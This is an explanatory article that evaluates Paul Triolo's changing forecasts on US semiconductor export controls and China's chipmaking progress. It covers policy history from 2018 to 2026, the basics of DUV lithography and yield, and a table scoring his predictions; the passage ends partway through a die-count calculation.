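# Paul Triolo's forecasts on US chip export controls and Chinese self-reliance

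## Who is Paul Triolo, and what did the United States restrict?

Paul Triolo is an American technology policy analyst who writes about China's chip industry and US attempts to hold it back through export controls. These rules require a licence, which officials often refuse, to sell certain goods or services to certain foreign buyers. They now cover advanced chips, the machines that make them, parts for the machines, and much of the engineering help that keeps the machines running. Triolo has long argued that the controls push China towards self-reliance, meaning the ability to make chips, and the tools and materials for them, without foreign suppliers. He also argues that the controls will not stop Chinese technical progress, though he was more pessimistic about Chinese chipmaking in 2020 and 2021.

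That argument combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Controls might make China try harder without the effort ever producing competitive chips. Or Chinese chips might stay mediocre while Chinese AI does well anyway, because companies stockpiled hardware, rented it abroad or used it more cleverly. Judging Triolo on these claims takes some knowledge of where he gets his information, how chips are made, and what Washington banned and when.

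### Career and sources

Triolo has a degree in electrical engineering and began his career at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. He then spent more than 25 years in the US government analysing China's rise as a technology power, according to his employer's biography, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. At Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, he founded and ran the technology and geopolitics practice. He helped clients there assess the combined risks of politics and new technology, according to the chip industry association's speaker page, SEMI's *Paul Triolo*. By October 2022 he had moved to Albright Stonebridge Group, now DGA-Albright Stonebridge, where he is a partner and leads its technology policy work.

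He has also contributed to DigiChina, a Stanford-based project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy. His contributor page there, *Paul Triolo*, lists publications tagged with topics that include semiconductors and military-civil fusion. Luo, Sacks and colleagues (2020) compiled DigiChina's survey of early export controls, *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, without him. More recently he has written for the journal *American Affairs* and on his own Substack, AIStackDecrypted. Chan recommends both to listeners in *Is China Building the Next Nvidia?*, a podcast interview with Triolo.

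Some of Triolo's evidence comes from people he does not name. In his October 2022 article for The China Project, *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same*, he cited an industry executive's estimate that a company like YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, could run for three months at most without software and other updates from its toolmakers. He did not give the executive's employer or country either, so readers cannot tell whether the executive knew YMTC's stock of spare parts or was guessing. Triolo has also taken part in Track 2 dialogues (unofficial talks between experts) with China on semiconductors and export controls, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*.

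Eurasia Group and DGA-Albright Stonebridge both sell advice on the kind of policy he comments on. The author note in The Wire China's *Paul Triolo* says his present firm works with semiconductor, consumer electronics, social media, and AI supply chain companies. Open to Debate's *Paul Triolo* describes him as client lead for several large and medium-sized AI clients. Neither names a client. Readers should know about these ties because companies in these industries can gain or lose a lot from export controls, but the ties are not evidence that he slanted a particular forecast.

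### How a chip gets made, and where a control can bite

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors in electronic design automation software. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics (owned by Siemens) lead the market for this software, and all three have most of their staff in the United States. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a study by the think tank CSIS, describes the software as one of four "chokepoints" that the United States controls. The other three are AI chip designs, chipmaking machines, and the components inside those machines.

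Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is China's most advanced. Foundries rank their processes by node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means denser and usually better chips. The number is now only a label, so no part of a 7 nm chip has to measure 7 nm.

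In a chip factory, or fab, machines build the chip up in layers on a silicon wafer, repeating the same cycle many times. Deposition tools lay down a film, lithography tools project a pattern onto it with light, etching tools cut the pattern out, and metrology tools check for errors. A country that wants to do this alone needs every type of machine, and replacing foreign machines is harder than market shares suggest. Chinese firms held 11 percent of the market for etching tools, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China, but their machines often could not replace foreign ones.

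Many of the machines also need maintenance every couple of days, as Sheehan (2022) points out in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, and the manufacturer's own engineers usually do it on site. A government can therefore hurt a fab by ordering those engineers home, even if the fab already owns all its equipment.

Memory is a separate business with its own factories. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash stores data when the power is off. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips stacked next to the processor, to get data fast enough to stay busy.

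China's position is weakest in lithography. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China. The finest line a machine can print is roughly k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process and in practice does not go much below 0.28. The best DUV machines have an aperture of 1.35, so their finest lines are about 40 nm wide and repeat every 80 nm.

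A 7 nm process needs some wiring that repeats about every 40 nm. A fab can still make this wiring with DUV by multi-patterning, which means printing one set of lines 80 nm apart and then a second set in the gaps. For the tightest features, it has to divide the spacing by four. There was never much doubt that this could work, since TSMC's first 7 nm process, in 2018, used no EUV.

Extra passes make each working chip more expensive. Every pass adds deposition, etching and cleaning, and each new pattern has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres. This lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. As a hypothetical example, if each extra pass ruined 1 percent of the chips, about 74 percent would survive thirty extra passes (0.99 to the power of 30). If each pass ruined 2 percent, only about 55 percent would. The fab pays for the whole wafer either way, and the extra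 passes tie up machines that could have been processing other wafers. A working 7 nm chip from a fab without EUV is therefore weak evidence about how many such chips the fab can make, or at what price.

### From one company to a whole country, 2018–2022

The United States first targeted single firms. In 2018 the Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment, from buying US components, and ZTE stopped operating until Xi Jinping interceded with Donald Trump. DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* (2018) quotes Tan Tieniu, a leading state scientist, telling legislators that the ban showed why China needed technologies under its own control. In the same year the US government persuaded the Dutch government not to license sales of ASML's most advanced machines to Chinese fabs.

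In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that exports to it needed a licence. This hurt Huawei, since MERICS counted 33 American companies among its 92 core suppliers. But Huawei could still get its best chips, which it designed itself and TSMC made in Taiwan, outside the reach of an ordinary US export rule.

The foreign direct product rule closed this gap by extending US controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. Practically every fab uses American tools, so the rule covers almost all chipmakers. The May 2020 version applied to chips Huawei had designed. Huawei could still have bought ready-made chips from other companies, so the department extended the rule to those in August. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after Huawei had stockpiled what it could. Two years later, Triolo wrote in The China Project that the measures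 had ended up "essentially crushing the firm's consumer business", though the full effect took more than two years to show.

SMIC followed in December 2020. Officials would by default refuse license applications for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and judge other applications case by case. The word "uniquely" narrowed the restriction considerably, because most DUV-era tools can make chips at both old and new nodes. SMIC kept buying equipment and had produced 7 nm chips by 2022.

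On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued rules that applied to the whole of China rather than to individual companies. Licence applications for the covered items faced a "presumption of denial". According to CSIS, the rules covered AI chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to cover chips for large data centres but not those in game consoles. The department also set a manufacturing threshold for each type of chip, and Triolo thinks each was set with a particular Chinese company in mind.

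| Type of chip | Threshold | What the number measures | Chinese company most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | 16/14 nm or below | Process node | SMIC |
| NAND flash memory | 128 layers or more | Layers of memory cells in the stack | YMTC |
| DRAM memory | 18 nm half-pitch or less | Half the distance between repeating features | CXMT |

All three companies were already producing at these levels, so the rules threatened existing production lines as well as future ones. The main restriction was that "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone physically in the United States) now needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. In response, American toolmakers pulled their staff out of virtually all the Chinese fabs they supported. One of them, Lam Research, expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in 2023. Foreign firms with fabs in China,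 such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, got a one-year reprieve.

The rules also had an obvious gap. The foreign direct product rule extended the chip restrictions to foreign companies, but Sheehan notes that it did not extend the tool restrictions to them. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could keep selling until their own governments introduced controls in 2023.

### Repairs and reversals, 2023–2026

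Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, responded to the 2022 rules by making versions for China, the A800 and H800, with links slow enough to comply. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the link-speed condition with limits on processing performance and on performance per unit of chip area, so slowing the links no longer made a chip exportable. It also tightened the restrictions on chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group, a consultancy, judged in its report *All In* that the package was more ambitious than the original rules. In December 2024 the department restricted HBM and two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 names to the Entity List. The HBM restriction matters particularly for AI because a Chinese foundry that can make good processors may still have no fast memory to put next to them.

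After that, US policy became inconsistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 officials restricted the H20, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for China, but by August they were licensing its sale there. Late that year, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

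The H200 is now the most powerful chip Nvidia can legally sell to China, and its most advanced chips remain barred. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed export applications one at a time. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and incur a 25 percent US tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

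Beijing also restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. News emerged that month that China would permit limited purchases. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that China aimed to ease a shortage of computing power for training AI models while still pursuing self-sufficiency. China issued import licences case by case. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

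By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had presumably already cleared US export controls. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later but did not resolve the dispute over AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

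As of December 2026, a Chinese company on the approved list can legally buy H200s if both governments agree, but Nvidia is not shipping any.

Renting American chips has become harder too. Chinese companies had been using them in data centres in Southeast Asia, which the older rules on physical shipments did not clearly prevent. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve Chinese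 customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a risk of diversion, and formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What the controls were meant to do

Whether the controls have failed depends on what they were for, and US officials have given more than one answer. The Commerce Department said the 2022 rules were meant to "prevent sensitive technologies with military applications from being acquired by" China's "military, intelligence, and security services", as quoted in a notice from the trade association WITA for an event with Triolo on the panel. Read literally, that aim is narrow, and whether it was met is nearly impossible to check from outside because nobody publishes what computing hardware the Chinese army uses.

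Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described the goal more broadly in September 2022. He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* interprets his remark as a sign of a fundamental change in strategy. A lead can at least be measured, and the United States could keep one even if China made a great deal of progress.

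The 2026 rule has a more modest stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

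None of these statements includes a promise to keep China from ever building its own chip industry. But the restrictions on tools and components make little sense unless they were partly meant to delay that industry. Sheehan described the 2022 rules as a bet that the damage to Chinese chipmaking would outweigh any gain from forcing Chinese firms to work with one another. He expected the effects to be devastating for one to three years. Four to ten years after the rules, a period that began in October 2026, he expected alternative supplies of many tools and parts. He thought these would more likely come from foreign firms removing American technology from their products than from Chinese invention.

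## What did Triolo predict, and how did his view change?

In 2020 Triolo expected US export controls to make China work harder on its own chip industry but to delay the results. By 2026 he was writing that the controls had moved the industry forward faster than anyone in it had thought possible. He has held throughout that controls increase China's effort, but he now thinks that effort can get further than he did in 2020.

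### Harder work and a longer wait, 2020–2021

Triolo and his colleague Kevin Allison wrote Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of Semiconductors* (2020) in the weeks before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. They expected tighter controls to spur "China's attempts to establish a separate R&D and production system", but thought Chinese firms were unlikely to join the top tier of chip manufacturers in the following decade. They also wrote that without EUV machines, SMIC might have "no viable path" to anything below 7–10 nm for the foreseeable future.

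Money was one reason. China had earmarked more than $200 billion for chips, with limited results by then. GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, had given up on 7 nm in 2018 because the tools cost too much. Triolo and Allison knew that TSMC had made 7 nm chips without EUV, but they doubted that SMIC's yields would be high enough to do the same profitably.

Eurasia Group also left some room for Chinese success. It argued that progress at the leading edge was slowing, so the gap would grow less quickly, and that Huawei had money and experience. Engineers could build systems out of weaker chips that were "good enough" for some uses, and China's size and its supply of engineers would "eventually produce breakthroughs". These few sentences near the end of the paper contain much of what Triolo argued in 2024. But Eurasia Group also predicted that if Washington restricted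 chipmaking equipment further, greater self-sufficiency would be "pushed further out".

A few months later, SMIC was on the Entity List and Triolo was gloomier. In *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* (*American Affairs*, spring 2021), he wrote that if the Biden administration kept blocking EUV sales, Chinese manufacturing would be "essentially frozen at around fourteen nanometers". He added that SMIC might manage some layers of a 7 nm chip with its DUV machines, but with major yield problems. The administration kept blocking EUV sales, and SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022.

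Lithography was only part of his case. If SMIC had to fall back on older technology, he thought, it would struggle to attract good managers and engineers. American and Japanese toolmakers were also hard to replace because they had developed their processes together with their customers over many generations of chips, which gave them knowledge that rivals could not easily reproduce or steal. Chinese toolmakers had much less of this experience. Naura, one of the leading ones, held 1 percent of the etching tool market in 2019.

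In 2021, Triolo reported the opposite argument without endorsing it. "Many have argued", he wrote, that US pressure would make Chinese companies "step up and overcome the many challenges" he had described. He cited the technology analyst Dan Wang, whose December 2020 Bloomberg piece was titled *New U.S. Restrictions Will Help Make China Great Again*, and thanked Wang for help with the article. Triolo himself expected progress to be uneven and the process to take "at least a decade or more". He took up the idea that pressure would bring Chinese success only later.

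### A question mark in October 2022

When the October 2022 rules came out, Triolo said the United States had "essentially declared war" on China's ability to use high-performance computing, according to The China Project's *New U.S. chip rules*. In a longer article for The China Project later that month, he predicted serious damage. He wrote that losing American engineers, spare parts and software updates put the future of many SMIC, YMTC and CXMT facilities in doubt, and that even fabs making older chips now faced a "glass ceiling" on upgrades.

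A subheading in the same article raised the possibility that the rules would mean short-term pain but long-term gain for China's chip industry. The gain Triolo had in mind would come as foreign suppliers adjusted and found "ways around some of the controls". This is close to what Sheehan expected at the time. Triolo was not yet arguing that Chinese toolmakers would replace American ones. He wrote only that the gain "could" happen, so the remark is hard to score as a forecast.

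### "The rocks of reality", 2024

By February 2024, Triolo had moved from asking questions to making a prediction. In *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, he wrote that the US approach "will founder on the rocks of reality". Huawei had released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC, and he called it an early sign of how Chinese companies would engineer their way around the restrictions. He argued that because chipmaking is applied science, "there is no single path" to a given level of performance, but many difficult ones, and that Chinese firms would find those that "work well enough".

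This is a good argument against the view that denying China a machine will permanently deny it whatever the machine makes. It is weaker against Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead, because having many paths doesn't mean that any of them is fast or cheap. China could reach every level of performance in its own way but years late each time, and that would satisfy an American official who wanted a lead.

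Triolo warned in the same article that success was not guaranteed, if success meant products comparable to the mainstream industry's. In November 2024, in *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, he wrote that the Chinese industry "seems unlikely to 'catch up'" with the rest of the world, partly because of the controls. Yet he ended that article by saying that the industry could "once again astonish the world" in 2025. The two statements are compatible, since the industry could surprise the world without catching up, but together they rule out very few outcomes.

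He also thought that comparing nodes, or the raw power of single chips, had become less useful. He wanted observers to look as well at how engineers combine chips into systems, at the software and developers around them, and at national policy. He has a point, because a data centre's output depends on much more than its processors. But he did not say what result, on this broader measure, would count as China falling short.

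### The verdict of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Triolo published an essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the *Cairo Review of Global Affairs*. That December, on a podcast with Kuo (2025), he discussed the history of the chip controls and Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. His fullest recent statement is *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), published in February. In it he wrote that the American strategy of controlling "choke points" in the supply chain "has now been shown to have failed", and that the October 2022 rules had given Chinese toolmakers "rocket fuel".

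His evidence that the strategy has failed is that Chinese officials and companies have responded "forcefully and effectively". It is easy to accept that the response has been forceful, but whether it has been effective depends on the standard. In the same article, he wrote that the day when Chinese firms are fully free of US technology is "still quite distant". If the strategy was meant to discourage China from building its own tools, it has failed, but the article does not show that it has failed to keep Chinese chips well behind American ones.

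Triolo turned to policy in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society from early 2026. The title refers to Sullivan's promise to guard a few technologies very strictly. Triolo thinks the controls have grown to cover whole supply chains. He wants the thresholds to move as technology advances, with the line for an advanced process, for instance, going from 16/14 nm to 3 or 2 nm. He would lift the controls on memory altogether. He accepts controls as "temporary instruments", but asks of the present ones, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?"

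He has also argued that Washington can now hold back Chinese toolmakers only by relaxing the controls on chipmaking tools, because Chinese fabs would go back to buying better American machines if they could. But *Innovation under Pressure* also reports that Chinese officials typically reject plans for new fabs if fewer than half of the tools are Chinese. If that is right, American companies would win back less of the market than they would have to for his argument to hold, at least for the older types of chip, where officials apply the rule most strictly.

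### How effort could turn into better chips

Across these articles, Triolo describes a process that begins when fabs lose their suppliers. Chinese fabs used to avoid Chinese machines because inferior tools would have put them at a disadvantage against foreign fabs with the best equipment, but the controls took away that choice. YMTC, cut off from American suppliers in 2022, worked with Naura to replace machines from Lam Research and Applied Materials.

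The orders then give toolmakers experience. A toolmaker learns what is wrong with its machine by running it in a working fab, and a fab with no alternative supplier has a strong reason to help fix it. Triolo calls each restricted fab a "technology incubator" for Chinese toolmakers. Memory fabs are especially useful because memory is easier to make than processors and does not need the most advanced lithography. Toolmakers can later apply what they learn there in processor fabs.

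In 2021, Triolo thought Chinese toolmakers would struggle, and one of his main reasons was the long partnership between foreign toolmakers and their customers. By 2024, he thought the controls had given Chinese toolmakers customers too. The controls likewise pushed Huawei toward SMIC, one step along the supply chain. In the February 2024 article, he reports that an industry insider told him SMIC's advanced processes probably "would have gone nowhere if Huawei had not lost access to TSMC". This is one anonymous opinion about a counterfactual, but it fits the rest of his account.

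Huawei coordinates the effort and has invested in companies all along the supply chain. It has also hired teams of equipment engineers and set up an experimental fab with a Shanghai research centre and Chinese toolmakers. *Innovation under Pressure* puts Huawei's network at about 2,000 companies, with about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography.

Finally, system design can partly make up for weaker chips. A smaller processor is less likely to contain a defect, so a larger share of them work, but each is less powerful. Huawei can recover some of the lost performance by giving the processors more memory and faster connections, and by joining many of them into one large system.

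### Does the effort lead to competitive chips?

The early steps are more convincing than the later ones. A Chinese toolmaker with new customers plausibly gets better at making tools, but rapid progress in etching does not produce a competitive chip if lithography stays behind. Foreign companies also keep improving, so a Chinese company can learn a great deal without narrowing the gap.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, compared the chips Nvidia and Huawei had announced and found that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. It projected that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027, and that Huawei's next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than the best one it already had. CFR argues for keeping the controls. Triolo would object that comparing single chips leaves out what Huawei does with whole systems.

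That objection does not apply to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which multiplies the power of each chip by the number made. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Clever system design can get more out of Huawei's chips, but it would need to improve their performance more than twenty-five-fold to close the gap. According to Epoch AI, the main limit for now is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. This is a serious problem for the last step in Triolo's account, which relies partly on fast memory to make up for weaker processors, because the United States restricts that memory too.

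CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a more favourable number, a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will have 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. This is good evidence that Chinese buyers are switching, but much weaker evidence that the chips are competitive. Nvidia cannot legally sell its best products in China, so companies there will buy the next best chip, even if it is a lot worse.

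Triolo concedes much of this. In *Innovation under Pressure*, he reports that SMIC was getting fewer than ten working Ascend chips from a wafer with room for about sixty, and he did not expect Chinese AI companies to move away from Nvidia in 2026. He also describes Huawei's leadership as a mixed blessing. He writes that SMIC had "buckled" under official pressure to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity, Huawei was poaching engineers from other chip companies, and the industry was splitting into two camps.

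However, he is selective about evidence against his view. He wrote that he would avoid data from organisations such as SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, because he thinks they have an interest in proving that the controls work. He relied largely on industry contacts, most of them unnamed, and said that none of the people he consulted had "a clear policy axe to grind", a claim readers cannot check.

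### Has he explained the change?

Triolo has partly explained why his view changed. *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* opens by saying that the landscape had "changed considerably" since he wrote in 2021. Many more Chinese chip designers had lost access to foreign foundries, so China's supply of advanced chips now depended on Chinese tools and fabs "to an extent not apparent in 2021". In 2026 he added that the industry was moving on a timetable "absolutely inconceivable" to anyone working in it before October 2022, including Chinese engineers. On this account, his early forecasts assumed that Chinese fabs would keep buying foreign tools whenever they could, but export controls then stopped them.

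That reasonably explains why he expected so little from Chinese toolmakers, but not why his 14 nm forecast failed. SMIC reached 7 nm before the October 2022 rules, largely with foreign machines it already had, so it did not need a surge in Chinese toolmaking. The simpler explanation is that Triolo underestimated what SMIC could do with DUV lithography.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Eurasia Group's 2020 forecast. Triolo and Allison had considered tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which were later imposed, and predicted that they would delay self-sufficiency. Triolo now says the limits brought it closer. Both could be true at different times, if fabs fell back at first and then got further than they otherwise would have. The phrase "short-term pain" in his October 2022 article hints at this, but he doesn't return to the 2020 forecast in any of these later articles to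 say so.

Triolo has not withdrawn some of his early pessimism, so that part may not need explaining. His forecast that Chinese firms were unlikely to reach the top tier within a decade runs until 2030, and his November 2024 statement that China seemed unlikely to catch up is consistent with it.

Triolo reviews his own work selectively. In February 2024 he guessed that Beijing would ask a large state-owned company to coordinate the chip industry. That November, in *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, he acknowledged that the job seemed to have gone to Huawei. In 2026 he updated a timeline from the November article and described the unofficial target of 50 percent Chinese tools as "in line with my predictions". He mentions the 2021 article only in a footnote, as an earlier part of the series, and does not mention the 14 nm forecast. He wrote in November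 2024 that nobody in the US government had expected Huawei and SMIC to produce a phone with a 7 nm chip, though he had not expected it in his 2021 article either.

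## Did Chinese chipmaking advance as he forecast?

Triolo's 2024 forecasts were fairly accurate about what Chinese companies could do with the foreign machines they already had, but his forecasts of when Chinese machines would replace them were much too early.

The table covers the dated forecasts in his articles from October 2022 to November 2024. A few are estimates he passed on or plans he attributed to SMIC, so not all the misses are his own. The table leaves out his 2021 forecast that SMIC would stall at around 14 nm, which had proved wrong by 2022.

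| Made | Claim | Condition | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | A company like YMTC could run for three months at most | No updates from toolmakers | About Jan 2023 | YMTC laid off thousands but kept producing | Wrong about YMTC; a total cutoff never came |
| Feb 2024 | SMIC has a fully domestic 14 nm line | None | End of 2024 | No sign of one | Missed |
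| Feb 2024 | Chinese fabs use some SMEE lithography machines on advanced lines | None | About early 2027 | Another company planned about five machines for 2026 | Late |
| Feb 2024 | Huawei has a full range of largely domestic chips | "Especially if" SMIC reaches 5 nm | 2025 | Phone processor made in China; AI chips relied on foreign parts | Partly right |
| Feb 2024 | A state-owned company leads the sector | None | 2024 | Huawei leads it | Wrong; he corrected it |
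| Feb 2024 | Some success in commercial production with EUV | Policy brings gains in DUV | 2027–30 | A prototype, but no known working chips | Open, probably too early |
| Nov 2024 | DUV takes SMIC no further than about 5 nm | Existing machines | None | Latest node falls short of 5 nm | Right so far |
| Nov 2024 | Capacity for about one million Ascend chips a year | Yield of about 40% | Late 2024 | No reliable count | Unproven |
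| Nov 2024 | EUV trial production | The system comes together in 2026 | 2026 | No sign of it | Condition apparently not met |
| Nov 2024 | EUV volume production | Same | 2027 | Official target for first working chips is 2028 | Very unlikely |

### Three months for YMTC

YMTC laid off thousands of employees in January 2023, about when the three months ran out, but it kept making flash memory. Industry reports that Triolo cited in 2024 suggest that it supplied the memory in Huawei's Pura 70 phone that year.

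The executive whose estimate Triolo passed on in The China Project assumed that toolmakers would stop providing updates. YMTC lost its American suppliers, but Japanese and Dutch companies could keep staff on site until their contracts ended. The executive may therefore have been right about a complete cutoff, but the estimate was far too pessimistic for YMTC under the October 2022 rules.

### What SMIC did with DUV

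Reports in the summer of 2022 said that SMIC had made chips with some layers at 7 nm, using DUV machines it already owned. Triolo wrote in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* that this had alarmed the US Defense Department. He thought it was why Washington set its threshold for processors at 16/14 nm, although the Dutch and Japanese governments wanted 10 nm or below.

Huawei's Mate 60 followed in August 2023. Its processor, the Kirin 9000S, showed that SMIC could make 7 nm chips in large enough numbers for a commercial phone. It was much weaker evidence of self-reliance, because SMIC had used ASML machines and well-known multi-patterning techniques. The phone's memory probably came from South Korea's SK Hynix, through a stockpile that Huawei had built up in 2020 and 2021.

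SMIC's latest known process is N+3. In November 2024, Triolo wrote in *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* that N+3 could come close to the density of TSMC's 6 nm process or Samsung's 5 nm process. He thought one more round of improvement might bring SMIC to slightly below TSMC's 5 nm, but that 3 nm was out of reach with DUV lithography.

A year later, the chip analysis firm TechInsights took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Its report *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the manufacturing process as SMIC's N+3 and found it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. So Triolo was slightly generous in the comparison with Samsung, but right about the general level. A second TechInsights report, *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro on SMIC* (2025), described N+3's performance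 as approaching the 5 nm class.

SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose data Triolo prefers to avoid, also examined the chip and found that its tightest wiring repeats every 32.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. That is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, but SMIC's process was 38 percent behind Intel's in transistor density. Wire spacing is only one of the things that determine how many transistors fit in a given area, so it can be misleading on its own.

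Splitting a DUV pattern in two only produces lines that repeat about every 40 nm, so to reach 32.5 nm SMIC must be dividing the pattern further, probably by four. In November 2024, one of Triolo's contacts told him that SMIC had not fully mastered this technique. SMIC has evidently learned it well enough to make a phone chip, though examining the phone doesn't show how many chips SMIC has to throw away.

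N+3 is still far behind the frontier. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts China's most advanced node as 7 nm and notes that TSMC now makes chips at 2 nm.

Triolo's forecast that Huawei's phone range would be largely domestic by 2025 was about right. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes the processor as "fully manufactured in China". But that phrase refers only to where the work was done, and SMIC still depends on foreign lithography machines. Triolo also expected SMIC to have much more capacity to make advanced chips for other Chinese designers by 2025. Instead, as he later reported, most of its advanced capacity went to Huawei.

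### The missing Chinese lithography machine

A fully domestic 14 nm line needs a Chinese immersion DUV machine, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. In December 2023, a state-owned backer of SMEE, China's best-known lithography company, announced on social media that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine. The backer later removed the post. Triolo called the machine a breakthrough two months later and thought fabs might be able to use it down to 7 nm.

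He was inconsistent about the timing. In one passage of the February 2024 article, he wrote that SMIC appeared to be aiming for a fully domestic 14 nm line by the end of that year. In another, he expected SMIC to turn to 14/10 nm "probably sometime in 2025–26", after proving its 40 and 28 nm lines. The second date was later, but it also looks too early.

By November 2024 he was describing SMEE as slow. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, SMEE was strongest in i-line equipment, an older type used for less advanced chips, but had only 4 percent of the world market for it.

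The immersion DUV machine that did reach production came from Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the company had begun "mass producing" the machines (Potkin, 2026). *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), The Kathmandu Post's version of the story, gives the plan as about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at about 130 a year. The Chinese machines still needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

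Triolo deserves some credit here. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, Aishengna is thought to have absorbed engineers from SMEE, one of its shareholders. A state-owned company is also leading this part of the industry, and he had guessed that one would lead the whole industry. But the same article reports that SMIC had been testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, Aishengna's other shareholder, since September 2025. If SMIC was still testing such a machine nine months after the deadline, it is very unlikely to have had a fully domestic 14 nm line in 2024.

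Low and colleagues, writing a month before the Aishengna news, took the mid-2030s as their starting estimate for when Chinese immersion machines would make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale. Five machines that still need testing do not meet that standard, but they are a reason to make the estimate somewhat earlier, since a company that delivers 20 machines in 2027 will learn quickly from the fabs that use them.

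### How many Ascend chips?

Triolo based his figure of one million Ascend chips a year on an estimate of SMIC's yield. Some reports had put the yield on the Ascend 910B at only 20 percent in summer 2024. He thought it had probably reached about 40 percent by October, doubling capacity to roughly a million.

The number of dies (chips before packaging) that fit on a wafer is approximately

candidate dies ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

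where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off.

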